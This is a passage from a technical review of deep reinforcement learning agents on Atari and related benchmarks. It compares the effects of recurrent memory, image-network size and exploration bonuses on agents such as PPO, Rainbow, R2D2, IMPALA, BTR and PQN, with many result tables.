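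A2C and PPO already collect consecutive steps from each copy of the game. A2C computes one gradient from the whole rollout, so a recurrent version only has to process each copy's steps in order. PPO normally shuffles the steps of its rollout and splits them into minibatches. A recurrent PPO cannot shuffle single steps, because each step needs the recurrent state from the previous one, so it shuffles whole sequences instead. With the 8 copies and 128 steps of the original Atari set-up, a feedforward minibatch holds 256 steps drawn at random from all eight copies, while a recurrent minibatch of the same size holds the complete sequences from two copies.

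Experience replay makes recurrent networks harder to train, because DQN and Rainbow learn from single transitions sampled at random from past play. Hausknecht and Stone tried two ways around this with a recurrent DQN. The first replayed whole episodes from the beginning and carried the recurrent state forward, which violates DQN's random sampling. The second started at a random point in an episode with the state set to zero and trained on a short segment. The two performed similarly, and Hausknecht and Stone used the second for their experiments. Starting from a zero state makes it harder to learn anything that depends on events before the segment.

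*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) introduced R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), a recurrent relative of DQN that learns from the experience of many parallel copies of the game. *Acme* (2020), which describes a software framework for such agents, explains that R2D2 saves the recurrent state in the replay buffer along with each sequence. A saved state goes stale because it came from older weights, and the current network may encode the same past differently. To bring the state up to date, R2D2 also saves some steps from before the sequence, called the burn-in. The network runs through these steps without learning from them, then trains on the sequence.

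It is less clear that the agent needs the saved states. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) presents R2D3, which extends R2D2 with recordings of expert play. In the paper's tests, saved states were no better than starting from a zero state with a burn-in.

### A memory brings other changes with it

Rainbow's batch of 32 transitions normally comes from about 32 unrelated moments. If a recurrent version trained on ten-step sequences, a batch of about 30 steps would cover only three stretches of play. A batch of 32 sequences would be as varied as before, but it would contain 320 steps and take more computation to process. Prioritised replay also has to change. R2D2 and R2D3 give each sequence a single priority that mixes the largest and the average training error within it.

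Hausknecht and Stone timed training on a graphics processor of the time. The backward pass took 13.6 milliseconds for DQN with four stacked images and 77.3 milliseconds for a recurrent network that saw one image at a time and trained over ten steps. Training the recurrent network over 30 steps raised this to 204.5 milliseconds, 15 times as long as DQN. A forward pass, which is all the agent needs to choose an action, took 4.0 milliseconds for DQN and about 2.5 milliseconds for the recurrent networks. With fixed computing time, a recurrent agent therefore makes far fewer updates, and the Sonic and 100,000-step experiments suggest that this can affect the result.

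The position of the LSTM layer also matters. In preliminary tests on the shooter Beam Rider, Hausknecht and Stone reported a 709% improvement when the LSTM replaced the network's first dense layer and 418% when it came after that layer. The second arrangement brought no improvement when a common extra operation was applied to the LSTM's output.

Segment length is another setting that has several effects. In IMPALA, the distributed actor-critic algorithm on which Irie and colleagues built their agents, it sets how far the gradient reaches back, how many real rewards go into the critic's targets, and how often the weights change. To isolate the first effect, they kept everything else the same and trained some agents with real-time recurrent learning, an older method that carries gradient information forward through the episode and needs no truncation.

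This test used two memory tasks from DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D games. In one, the agent must select an object that does not match, and episodes last about 100 steps. The other is a maze task with episodes of about 1,000 steps.

| Segment length | Object task, truncated | Object task, full gradient | Maze task, truncated | Maze task, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 54.5 | 61.8 | 15.8 | 40.2 |
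| 50 steps | 61.4 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 52.3 |
| 100 steps | 61.7 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 54.8 |

Truncation hurt most when the segments were much shorter than the episodes. On the maze task, however, the agents with the full gradient also improved as the segments grew, from 40.2 to 54.8, even though their gradient always covered the whole episode. The segment length must therefore have affected learning in some other way, possibly through the critic's targets or the timing of the updates. Each score is the average of three training runs. The image network was pretrained and frozen, so the experiment tests only the memory and the layers above it.

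### Memory on ordinary Atari games

Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent DQN, which used an LSTM, received one image per step instead of four and trained on ten-step sequences. Its scores differed significantly from those of their feedforward DQN on only two of nine ordinary Atari games. It scored higher on Frostbite (2,875 against 519), where it learned to get past the first level reliably, and lower on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). Giving the recurrent agent four stacked images as well did not help.

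They then made the games flicker by blanking each image with probability one half. The feedforward DQN received the last ten images, which gave both agents the same history. On flickering Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent agent reached 12.1 and the feedforward agent −9.9. A stack of ten images contains at least two visible ones about 99% of the time, so the feedforward agent nearly always had enough information to estimate the ball's direction but failed to learn how to use it.

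Pong was an exception. On the nine other flickering games, the recurrent and feedforward agents differed significantly only on Beam Rider, where the recurrent agent scored 618 and the feedforward agent 1,686. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that a recurrent layer is a workable alternative to stacking images but has no systematic advantage. However, when agents trained on normal games were tested on flickering ones, the recurrent agent kept more of its score.

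Mnih and colleagues ran the largest early test of recurrence in policy-gradient algorithms. They trained A3C on 57 Atari games for four days, with and without a 256-cell LSTM layer, and started the test games from positions taken from human play.

| Result over 57 games | Feedforward A3C | Recurrent A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean human-normalised score | 496.8% | 623.0% |
| Median human-normalised score | 116.6% | 112.6% |
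| Games with the higher score | 18 | 37 |

The other two games were tied. A few large gains can raise a mean considerably, and on Defender the score rose from 56,533 to 233,022. Memory cannot help much when an agent seldom finds a reward to learn from, and neither agent did well on any of the seven hard-exploration games. The recurrent agent was ahead on three of them, behind on three and level on one.

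The comparison only partly isolates the effect of memory. Mnih and colleagues added the LSTM cells on top of the feedforward network, so the recurrent agent also had more weights. If these agents used the five-step rollouts of the paper's smaller experiments, the gradient reached back only a third of a second of game time. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the larger network or better short-term motion tracking rather than from remembering distant events.

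R2D2 is the strongest case for memory in a value-based agent. Kapturowski and colleagues reported that it quadrupled the previous best result on 57 Atari games, using one network design and one set of hyperparameters. Because that comparison is with earlier agents, it measures the effect of the whole system, not of memory alone. According to Irie and colleagues, the R2D2 experiments also include certain Atari games on which recurrent agents beat feedforward ones given four stacked images, so the benefit was not confined to games with obvious hidden information.

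Irie and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on five of the games Kapturowski and colleagues had used to examine R2D2. All their agents saw four stacked images and trained for 200 million steps, and the recurrent agents trained on 50-step segments. The margins are standard deviations.

| Game | Feedforward | Recurrent, truncated | Recurrent, full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 234 ± 12 | 305 ± 29 | 275 ± 53 |
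| Gravitar | 1,084 ± 54 | 1,269 ± 11 | 1,670 ± 358 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,020 ± 305 | 3,953 ± 497 | 3,346 ± 442 |
| Q*bert | 7,746 ± 1,356 | 11,298 ± 615 | 12,484 ± 1,524 |
| Seaquest | 4,640 ± 3,998 | 12,401 ± 1,694 | 12,862 ± 961 |

The ordinary recurrent agent beat the feedforward agent on all five games, by 17% on Gravitar and 167% on Seaquest. The full gradient brought no consistent further gain, so 50-step segments seem long enough for most of these games. But researchers chose these five games to study a recurrent agent, so they are not a random sample of Atari games. The gain on Seaquest also conflicts with the A3C result, where the feedforward agent scored 2,355 and the recurrent agent 1,326. Memory can evidently help or hurt on the same game, depending on the algorithm, the network and the amount of training.

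Irie and colleagues found less benefit from recurrence on Procgen, where they ran some games in a mode that shows the agent only part of the level. The recurrent policy had a clear advantage only on Chaser, a relative of Ms. Pac-Man in which an agent gains from keeping track of how long its power pellets will last. It also brought some improvement on Dodgeball in the restricted mode. They saw no notable difference on Caveflyer, Jumper and Maze.

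### The RND study: memory and the discount factor

Burda and colleagues compared recurrent and feedforward PPO agents on Montezuma's Revenge as part of their work on random network distillation (RND). RND gives the agent a bonus for novelty. It uses two networks that both look at the next image. The first, $f$, has random weights that never change. The second, $\hat f$, trains to reproduce the outputs of the first on the images the agent has seen. The bonus is the remaining error:

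$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The error shrinks for familiar images and stays large for unfamiliar ones, so the agent receives a larger bonus in places it has rarely visited. The bonus works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, including Rainbow.

Burda and colleagues gave PPO's critic two outputs, one for the game's own rewards and one for the novelty bonus. This let them use a different discount factor for each and count future novelty bonuses past the end of a game.

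The recurrent policy used a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM. Both policies took four stacked images as input and had the same convolutional layers. Burda and colleagues chose the layer sizes so that the two networks had about the same number of weights, which removes one of the problems with the A3C comparison.

Burda and colleagues expected the recurrent policy to do better in Montezuma's Revenge because part of the game's state is hidden from the agent. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both reward streams, it did worse than the feedforward policy, and its runs were less stable. Raising the discount factor for the game's rewards to 0.999, while keeping 0.99 for the bonus, greatly improved the feedforward agent. At this setting, the recurrent policy beat the feedforward one at all three scales tested: 32, 128 and 1,024 copies of the game, or about 0.5, 2 and 16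 billion frames. With 1,024 copies, the recurrent agents averaged 10,070 points at the end of training.

One plausible reason is that remembering distant events helps only if the agent gives enough weight to distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, remembering a key for 300 steps is worth almost nothing, while with 0.999 the reward for it keeps most of its value. Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation.

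They also found that scores kept rising with more copies of the game, but levelled off sooner for the feedforward policy. This may be because a recurrent minibatch consists of whole sequences, so it needs more copies to be equally varied. With 128 copies and four minibatches, each minibatch holds 32 sequences, compared with two in the original PPO set-up.

A footnote in the paper weakens the evidence about discount factors. The feedforward policy's results in that experiment averaged five seeds, and when Burda and colleagues reran the best setting with ten different seeds, the scores were very different. They thought the likely cause was that a few discrete choices, such as leaving the first room to the left or right, largely decide how a run ends, so extreme results are common. The first runs also used an earlier version of the code. Burda and colleagues recommended comparing later agents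 with the second set of runs.

The recurrent policy did worse than the feedforward one at 0.99 and better at 0.999, but these results also come from separate experiments. If five runs and ten runs of one setting can differ so much, some of the reversal may be chance. The result at 0.999 is better supported, because it held at three scales and Burda and colleagues reproduced it with their published code.

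They then used the recurrent policy, with a discount factor of 0.999 for the game's rewards, to compare three versions of PPO on six hard-exploration games. One version had the RND bonus, one had no bonus, and one had a dynamics bonus, which rewards the agent when it fails to predict features of the next image from the current image and its action. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

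| Game | PPO with RND | PPO without bonus | PPO with dynamics bonus | Best earlier result | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

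RND more than tripled PPO's score on Montezuma's Revenge and raised its score on Venture from zero to above human level. It made little difference on Gravitar, Pitfall! and Solaris. All three versions had the same memory and discount factor for the game's rewards, so these gaps isolate the effect of the bonus much better than a comparison with another paper's agent would.

The dynamics bonus did worse than no bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Sticky actions make it impossible to predict whether an agent at the edge of a room will cross into the next one, so the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms to collect the bonus for its failed predictions.

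Recurrent policies also did not solve the first level's puzzle, in which the agent must save keys for the last two doors. A recurrent policy can keep track of its keys, but Burda and colleagues found that their agents received too little reward for saving them and only rarely discovered the right plan by chance.

### Separating the algorithm from the memory

A recurrent PPO agent that beats a feedforward Rainbow agent could owe its win to the algorithm, to the memory or to both. Four agents are needed to tell these apart: PPO and Rainbow, each with and without a memory. Invented scores show what can go wrong with only two:

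| Algorithm | Feedforward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40 | 70 |
| Rainbow | 60 | 80 |

A paper that compared only recurrent PPO with feedforward Rainbow would report scores of 70 and 60 and conclude that PPO is better. With the same kind of network, Rainbow scores higher, by 20 points if both are feedforward and by 10 if both are recurrent. Recurrence adds 30 points to PPO's score and 20 to Rainbow's in this example, so one cannot subtract the gain measured on one algorithm from the other's score.

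Recurrence is likely to help some algorithms more than others. Value-based algorithms learn from their own estimates for the next observation. When one observation stands for two different situations, the estimate blends the two, and the error spreads to earlier steps. A policy-gradient algorithm that learns from the full sum of real rewards avoids this problem. Ordinary PPO and A2C fall in between, because they combine real rewards with the critic's estimates.

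Jin, Keutzer and Levine (2017), in *Regret Minimization for Partially Observable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested feedforward agents on three versions of Pong: the normal game, one that showed the agent a single image instead of four, and one with a hidden strip in the middle of the screen. Deep Q-learning (DQN with two of Rainbow's additions) learned more slowly and played worse when part of the game was hidden. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, generally needed more play but seemed little affected. In a corridor level of the shooter Doom, TRPO was the best of the agents tested, and deep Q-learning did worse when a square hid the centre of the view.

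TRPO did not have an advantage on every task with a limited view. On a series of Minecraft rooms and corridors, deep Q-learning could learn on a faster schedule than TRPO. Still, the Pong and Doom results suggest that memory may help Rainbow more than PPO in games with much hidden state, because hidden state hurts feedforward Rainbow more.

A fair four-way test would also have to tune each agent separately and match the network sizes. Given the RND study's results, it should account for the discount factor too. If the discount factor can reverse the effect of memory, the test should cover at least two values, which makes eight agents. On Montezuma's Revenge, each agent would need many seeds.

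Mnih and colleagues trained feedforward and recurrent A3C and compared them with feedforward value-based agents, whose scores they took from other papers. Hausknecht and Stone compared DQN with and without a memory, and Irie and colleagues did the same for an actor-critic algorithm. None of these studies trained all four agents in the design under the same rules. Their results cannot be combined to make that comparison, because the studies differ in training length, image network and test conditions.

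Comparisons between recurrent agents alone also do not show which kind of algorithm is better. Irie and colleagues quote results from the R2D2 paper for the two DeepMind Lab memory tasks, where all the agents had a memory and trained on 10 billion frames. On the object task, the value-based R2D2 scored 2.3, the actor-critic IMPALA 39.0, and a modified R2D2 63.6, so the ranking depended on the version of R2D2. On the maze task, all three scored between 45.9 and 49.0.

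On Obstacle Tower, Booth's recurrent PPO beat the feedforward Rainbow of Juliani and colleagues by 6.6 floors, but its memory accounts for less than one of those floors.

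## Size and type of the image network

New image networks, like memory layers, are often introduced together with new algorithms, so the effects of the network and the algorithm are easy to confuse. Since 2018, many agents have replaced DQN's three convolutional layers with the deeper network from the IMPALA algorithm. On Atari, the new network has often raised scores at least as much as the accompanying change of algorithm.

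### The two standard networks

The three-layer network's convolutional filters are 8 by 8, 4 by 4 and 3 by 3, with strides of 4, 2 and 1, according to the layer listing in *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They reduce an 84 by 84 screen to a 7 by 7 grid with 64 features per cell, and the resulting 3,136 numbers feed a dense layer of 512 units. With 18 possible actions, the network has about 1.7 million weights. About 95% of them are in the dense layer, and the convolutional layers have only 78,000.

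Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) introduced the deeper network in *IMPALA*. It has 15 convolutional layers in three stacks with the same structure. Each stack starts with a layer of 3 by 3 filters and a max-pooling step, which keeps the strongest signal in each small patch and halves the width and height of the picture. Two residual blocks follow, each of which passes its input through two more convolutional layers and adds the result to the input. This gives the gradient a short path back through the network. The layers have 16 filters in the first stack and 32 in the other two.

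Espeholt and colleagues count 1.6 million parameters in the residual network, including an LSTM layer that they left out on Atari. With Atari's four stacked images as input, its 15 convolutional layers have about 98,000 weights, only a quarter more than the three-layer network's. It needs more computation because its early layers work on an almost full-size image. The layer sizes imply about 54 million multiplications per decision, compared with about 9 million for the three-layer network.

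### The effect of depth in IMPALA's own tests

The IMPALA algorithm is related to A2C and built to run on many machines. Separate actors play the game and send stretches of play to a central learner. By the time a stretch arrives, the learner's policy has changed, so the learner weights each step by its own probability of taking the action divided by the actor's, capped at 1. When the two policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the update is the same as A2C's.

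Espeholt and colleagues trained A3C and IMPALA with both networks for 200 million frames per game. The table gives the mean human-normalised score over 57 Atari games.

| Algorithm | Three-layer network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 285.9% | 503.6% |
| IMPALA | 466.4% | 957.6% |

Replacing the small network with the deep residual one multiplied the mean score by 1.8 for A3C and 2.1 for IMPALA. Replacing A3C with IMPALA multiplied it by 1.6 with the small network and 1.9 with the deep one. A comparison of A3C on the deep network with IMPALA on the small one would therefore have ranked A3C first.

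IMPALA also scored higher with the residual network than with the small one on 50 games, lower on three and the same on four. On Q*bert its score rose from 18,901 to 351,200. These gains came even though all four agents used the same hyperparameters, which Espeholt and colleagues had tuned for A3C with the small network on six games.

How much a network helps depends on the task as well as the algorithm. The algorithm mattered more on DMLab-30, where a single agent had to learn 30 first-person tasks in DeepMind Lab at once. IMPALA scored 37.1% there with a small network and 46.5% with the deep one, while A3C scored 23.8% with the deep one.

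### Procgen's model-size experiment

Cobbe and colleagues compared networks more systematically, using PPO. They tested the three-layer network and three versions of the residual network, with the usual number of filters, twice as many and four times as many. They trained each network on every Procgen game for 200 million steps, with three seeds. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, so the widest version had about 16 times as many weights as the residual network of the usual width.

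In the experiment, the three-layer network failed almost completely, and wider residual networks learned faster. The wider networks also did better on new levels after training on only 500, although the improvement varied by game. The default PPO agent needed about 24 GPU hours per game.

Cobbe and colleagues also lowered the learning rate as the network grew, dividing it by $\sqrt{k}$ for a network $k$ times as wide. The reason lies in how the weights start out. The usual method draws each initial weight with a typical size proportional to

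$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of connections into and out of the layer. Four times the width makes the weights half as large. Because the learning rate sets the size of Adam's steps, an unchanged rate would change the wide network's weights twice as much in proportion. The wide network might then have trained badly for a reason unrelated to its size. Halving the rate, from 0.0005 to 0.00025, removes this difference.

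Cobbe and colleagues trained the three-layer network with the same learning rate as the ordinary residual network. They searched over other settings, including the batch size and the number of passes, and found no obvious gains, but they do not report searching for a learning rate that suits the small network. A better learning rate might have improved its results, but the network did so badly that a full recovery seems unlikely.

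### When a larger network hurts PPO

Other experiments suggest the opposite, that PPO breaks down on large networks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, trace this to clipping. Once clipping has cut a sample's gradient to zero, updates from other samples can push its ratio $\rho$ further past the limit, and nothing pulls it back. Their algorithm, SPO, replaces PPO's clipped objective with

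$$\rho \hat A - \frac{|\hat A|}{2\epsilon}(\rho - 1)^2$$

and changes nothing else. For an action with a positive advantage, this objective peaks at $\rho = 1 + \epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the probability of a good jump has risen from 0.20 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. PPO's slope there is zero. SPO's slope is $-2\hat A$, which pushes the probability back down.

Xie and colleagues trained PPO and SPO on six simulated robots, using policy networks of three and seven layers and five seeds. With three layers, each algorithm scored higher on three robots, but with seven, SPO scored higher on all six. From three layers to seven, PPO's score fell on every robot, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003, while SPO's rose on five. PPO's average probability ratio also moved far from 1 on the deeper network, at one point by more than 4,000.

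They then tested on Atari, replacing the three-layer image network with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network with about 11 million weights. These agents trained for 10 million steps, or 40 million frames, with three seeds. SPO improved significantly with the larger network, while PPO could not limit its probability ratios, even with $\epsilon$ lowered to 0.1.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the Procgen results, where PPO improved with every increase in network size. Differences in settings probably explain some of the conflict. Xie and colleagues deliberately left all hyperparameters unchanged when they deepened the networks for the robot tasks, whereas Cobbe and colleagues rescaled the learning rate. PPO on Procgen also averaged each gradient over 8,192 samples, while the Atari runs collected only 1,024 steps per rollout. PPO can evidently use a larger network, but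 perhaps not with settings chosen for a small one.

*Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) follows the same Atari protocol, with ResNet-18 and three seeds. It reports a new variant of PPO that often matches or beats SPO and reaches higher returns than PPO on games such as Beam Rider and Road Runner. All the agents use the same network, but if PPO with its usual settings fails on ResNet-18, the comparison still favours the new algorithms.

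### Rainbow with the residual network

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) made six changes to Rainbow in *Beyond The Rainbow* and called the result BTR. The largest change is the residual network at twice its usual width. The others are an extra max-pooling layer, a limit on the size of the convolutional weights (spectral normalisation), a more flexible way to predict the distribution of returns, a bonus in the training target for actions the policy already favours, and running 64 copies of the game in parallel.

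After 200 million frames on 60 Atari games, BTR reached an interquartile mean of 7.4, against 1.9 for Rainbow. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the human-normalised scores, so 1 is human level. A BTR run took under 12 hours on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, while a Rainbow run took 35 hours. BTR has 2.9 million weights and makes 781,000 updates, compared with 12.5 million updates for Rainbow.

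Clark and colleagues also ran tests on five games chosen to represent the whole set, which make it possible to estimate how much of this lead the network explains:

| Agent | Interquartile mean, five games |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, Dopamine's reduced version | 1.3 |
| Rainbow, full version | 3.6 |
| Rainbow with the residual network | 6.3 |
| BTR | 7.7 |

The residual network alone closes about two-thirds of the gap between the full Rainbow and BTR. Removing it lowered BTR's score more than removing any other component. Clark and colleagues report an effect of +142%, which implies that BTR without it scored about 3.2, slightly below the full Rainbow. On the shooter Phoenix, BTR scored 330,000 with the residual network and 21,000 without it.

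BTR's lead also depends on which version of Rainbow it is compared with. Rainbow's score of 1.9 in the 60-game comparison seems to come from the reduced version in Google's Dopamine library, since the scores on single games closely match that version's. On five games, BTR scores six times as high as the reduced version but about twice as high as the full Rainbow.

Still, some of BTR's progress comes from changes other than its bigger network. On Procgen, Clark and colleagues compared it with the Rainbow agent of Cobbe and colleagues, whose residual network was twice as wide as BTR's. BTR scored higher with the smaller network and trained in 8 hours instead of 41.

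### Wider is not always better

Widening the dense layer after the image layers can lower Rainbow's score. *Don't Flatten, Tokenize! Unlocking the Key to SoftMoE's Efficacy in Deep RL* (Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2024) reports this drop for Rainbow with the residual network. Earlier work had avoided it by replacing the dense layer with a soft mixture of experts, a set of small subnetworks that each process weighted blends of the image features.

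Sokar and colleagues tested variants of the mixture of experts to see which parts mattered, running each on 20 Atari games with five seeds. One run of 200 million frames took six to eight days. A single widened expert did about as well as many. The way features entered the mixture mattered most. The usual network flattens its final grid into one long list of numbers, whereas the mixture keeps each grid cell's features together as a token, which preserves the layout of the picture. Shuffling the features before forming tokens gave the worst result of the schemes they tried.

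They note that PPO had not gained from these mixtures as Rainbow had. A better network can therefore change the ranking of two algorithms even when both use it. The study of hyperparameter consistency found that the best width can also depend on how long training lasts.

### PQN and layer normalisation

The design of the network can also affect which algorithms are workable. DQN and Rainbow rely on a target network and a large replay buffer for stability. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) removed both and stabilised Q-learning with layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. This bounds the size of the features passed on, whichever policy collected the data, and so limits how far the value estimate for the next situation can diverge. The paper also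 proves that a sufficiently wide network converges with layer normalisation and a small penalty on large weights.

PQN (parallelised Q-network) plays many copies of the game at once and learns from short rollouts, much as PPO does. Like PPO, it has a setting $\lambda$, which worked best at 0.65. On ten Atari games, PQN learned faster than PPO, reached higher final scores, and trained in one hour instead of two and a half. Over all 57 games, it needed about 100 million more frames than Rainbow to match its median score, but the extra frames took half an hour, while a full Rainbow run takes around three days. PQN beat human scores on 40 games and was weakest on hard-exploration games. These results come from three seeds.

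PQN did significantly worse on the ten games without layer normalisation. Layer normalisation is part of the network and could also be added to PPO, so a full comparison of Q-learning and the policy gradient would need to test both algorithms with and without it.

*Hadamax Encoding* (Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet, 2025) changed PQN's image network but none of its hyperparameters. It replaced each of the three convolutional layers with two parallel ones whose outputs are multiplied together, shrank the picture by max-pooling, and used GELU, a smoother version of the usual activation function. Across 57 games, with 200 million frames and five seeds, the median score rose by 80%. The new PQN matched Rainbow after about 90 million frames, while the original needed about 260 million. It also beat PQN with the 15-layer residual network, so adding depth was not the only way to improve PQN's score.

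The same network raised the score of C51, which uses only the distributional part of Rainbow, by about 70% on ten games. However, performance dropped drastically when Clark and colleagues tried one of the network's components, GELU, in BTR, though they tested such ideas with only one run on each of three games.

### Where the strongest agents stand

BTR is not the highest-scoring Atari agent at 200 million frames. Clark and colleagues compare it with MEME, a recurrent value-based agent, and Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside it:

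| | BTR | MEME | Dreamer-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean, 60 games | 7.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Weights | 2.9 million | More than 20 million | 200 million |
| Updates | 781,000 | 3.75 million | 1.5 million |
| Days on an A100 graphics processor | 0.9 | Not reported | 7.7 |
| Memory | No | Yes | Yes |

All three score far higher than the published Rainbow and differ from it in network size. PQN is well behind them. On the five test games it scored 3.9 after 400 million frames, while BTR scored 12.2 after 200 million, with both agents told when they lost a life. PPO scored below PQN in the tests of Gallici and colleagues, so the published PPO and A2C agents are even further behind. These figures don't show how well PPO or A2C could do with an equally good network and settings to match.

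A better image network helps much less on the hard-exploration games. The table compares IMPALA with both networks, and Dopamine's Rainbow with BTR. The pairs come from different papers with different test rules, so scores are comparable only within a pair.

| Game | IMPALA, three-layer | IMPALA, residual | Rainbow | BTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 33 | 34 |
| Gravitar | 212 | 360 | 1,249 | 4,253 |
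| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Pitfall! | −11 | −2 | −27 | 0 |
| Private Eye | 92 | 99 | 21,353 | 100 |
| Solaris | 2,368 | 2,365 | 1,686 | 6,301 |
| Venture | 0 | 0 | 1,537 | 1 |

IMPALA's residual network brought a clear gain only on Gravitar. BTR, despite its improvements on Rainbow, did far worse than the original on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture. Clark and colleagues attribute its weakness on such games to the lack of an explicit exploration component. *Agent57* (2020) reports that MuZero, which plans ahead with a learned model, scores 741,813 on Alien, about a hundred times the human average, but only 0.4 on Venture. The agent itself, which is rewarded for exploring, scores 2,624 on Venture and was the first to beat the human reference on all 57 games, but it needed 90 billion frames, 450 times the usual amount.

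## Exploration bonuses tested on one shared agent

On Montezuma's Revenge, the original Rainbow agent of Hessel and colleagues averaged 384 points, while the PPO agent that Burda and colleagues trained without an exploration bonus averaged 2,497. The two experiments differed in much more than the algorithm, so this gap alone doesn't show that PPO copes better with sparse rewards.

| | Rainbow, 384 points | PPO, 2,497 points |
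|---|---|---|
| Frames of training | 200 million | 1.97 billion |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Memory | Four stacked images | Four stacked images and a recurrent layer |
| Copies of the game | 1 | 128 |
| Randomness in the game | Up to 30 idle moves at the start | Sticky actions |
| Longest episode | 108,000 frames | 18,000 frames |
| Losing a life in training | Ends the episode | Does not end it |
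| Reported score | Best saved network, 200 test episodes | Average at the end of training |

The extra play, the memory and the higher discount factor probably helped PPO. Sticky actions made its task harder, and reporting the best saved network inflates Rainbow's score. The starting position alone can change a score a lot. Rainbow averaged 154 when Hessel and colleagues started its test games from positions in human play.

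### The same Rainbow for every bonus

Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, dealt with such differences by adding each exploration method to the same Rainbow agent. They extended the test from about a dozen games to 60 in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021). They used the reduced Rainbow from Google's Dopamine library with its published settings, and trained every method for 200 million frames per game, with sticky actions and five seeds.

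The baseline was $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the share of random moves falls from 100% to 1% over the first million frames. The bonus methods also used these random moves, but trained on a changed reward:

$$r = r_{\text{game}} + \beta\, r_{\text{bonus}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts against points. The methods differ in how they measure novelty.

Pseudo-counts estimate how often the agent has seen an image. Exact counts are useless on Atari because hardly any screen repeats exactly, so a model learns to assign a probability to each image. If $\rho$ is the probability of an image before the model trains on it once more and $\rho'$ is the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count and the bonus are

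$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{bonus}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N}}$$

If the probability rises from 0.040 to 0.050, the pseudo-count is 3.8, as if the agent had seen the image about four times, and the bonus is 0.51. If the probability rises only to 0.0404, the pseudo-count is 96 and the bonus is 0.10. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested two such models: CTS, which Bellemare and colleagues used in 2016, and PixelCNN, a neural network.

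The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) works like the dynamics bonus in the RND study, but it learns which image features to predict. One network is trained to identify the action that led from one image to the next, so the features track only what the agent can influence. RND's bonus is instead the error in imitating a fixed random network. Noisy networks, Rainbow's original exploration method, add no bonus.

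The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual in exploration research. They tried eight weights for CTS and searched over two settings for each of the other bonuses. Noisy networks kept their published settings, so the bonuses had an advantage on this game.

### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

| Method | 50 million frames | 100 million frames | 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
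| $\epsilon$-greedy | 553 | 780 | 780 |
| Noisy networks | 2,493 | 2,486 | 2,435 |
| ICM | 1,161 | 2,450 | 2,796 |
| PixelCNN | 2,529 | 4,365 | 4,652 |
| CTS | 2,550 | 5,119 | 5,028 |
| RND | 2,790 | 5,189 | 5,199 |

All the bonuses reached about 2,500 points, and the best reached about 5,000, slightly above the human average of 4,753. RND was no better than CTS, which was two years older.

Rainbow with noisy networks scored 2,435, almost the same as the PPO agent's 2,497. Rainbow had a tenth of the play, no memory and a discount factor of 0.99. The gap of more than 2,000 points in the opening comparison is therefore no evidence that PPO's update rule suits the game better. It is unclear which change raised Rainbow's score from 384, because the Dopamine program and the test rules both differed from those of Hessel and colleagues. Burda and colleagues also noted that agents could reliably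 reach about 2,500 points without special exploration methods.

The old bonuses also scored higher on a stronger base agent. The pseudo-count agent that Bellemare and colleagues built on DQN scored 3,700 after 100 million frames, while CTS on Rainbow scored 5,119. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that recent gains on the game may come more from changes in the agent than from better exploration. This is plausible for the gains from one bonus to the next, but their own results show that using a bonus matters a great deal, since three of the bonuses scored about six times as high as $\epsilon$-greedy on the same Rainbow.

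### The other hard games

The picture was very different on the other six hard-exploration games. These are the scores after 200 million frames:

| Game | $\epsilon$-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 | −11 | −36 | −16 |
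| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
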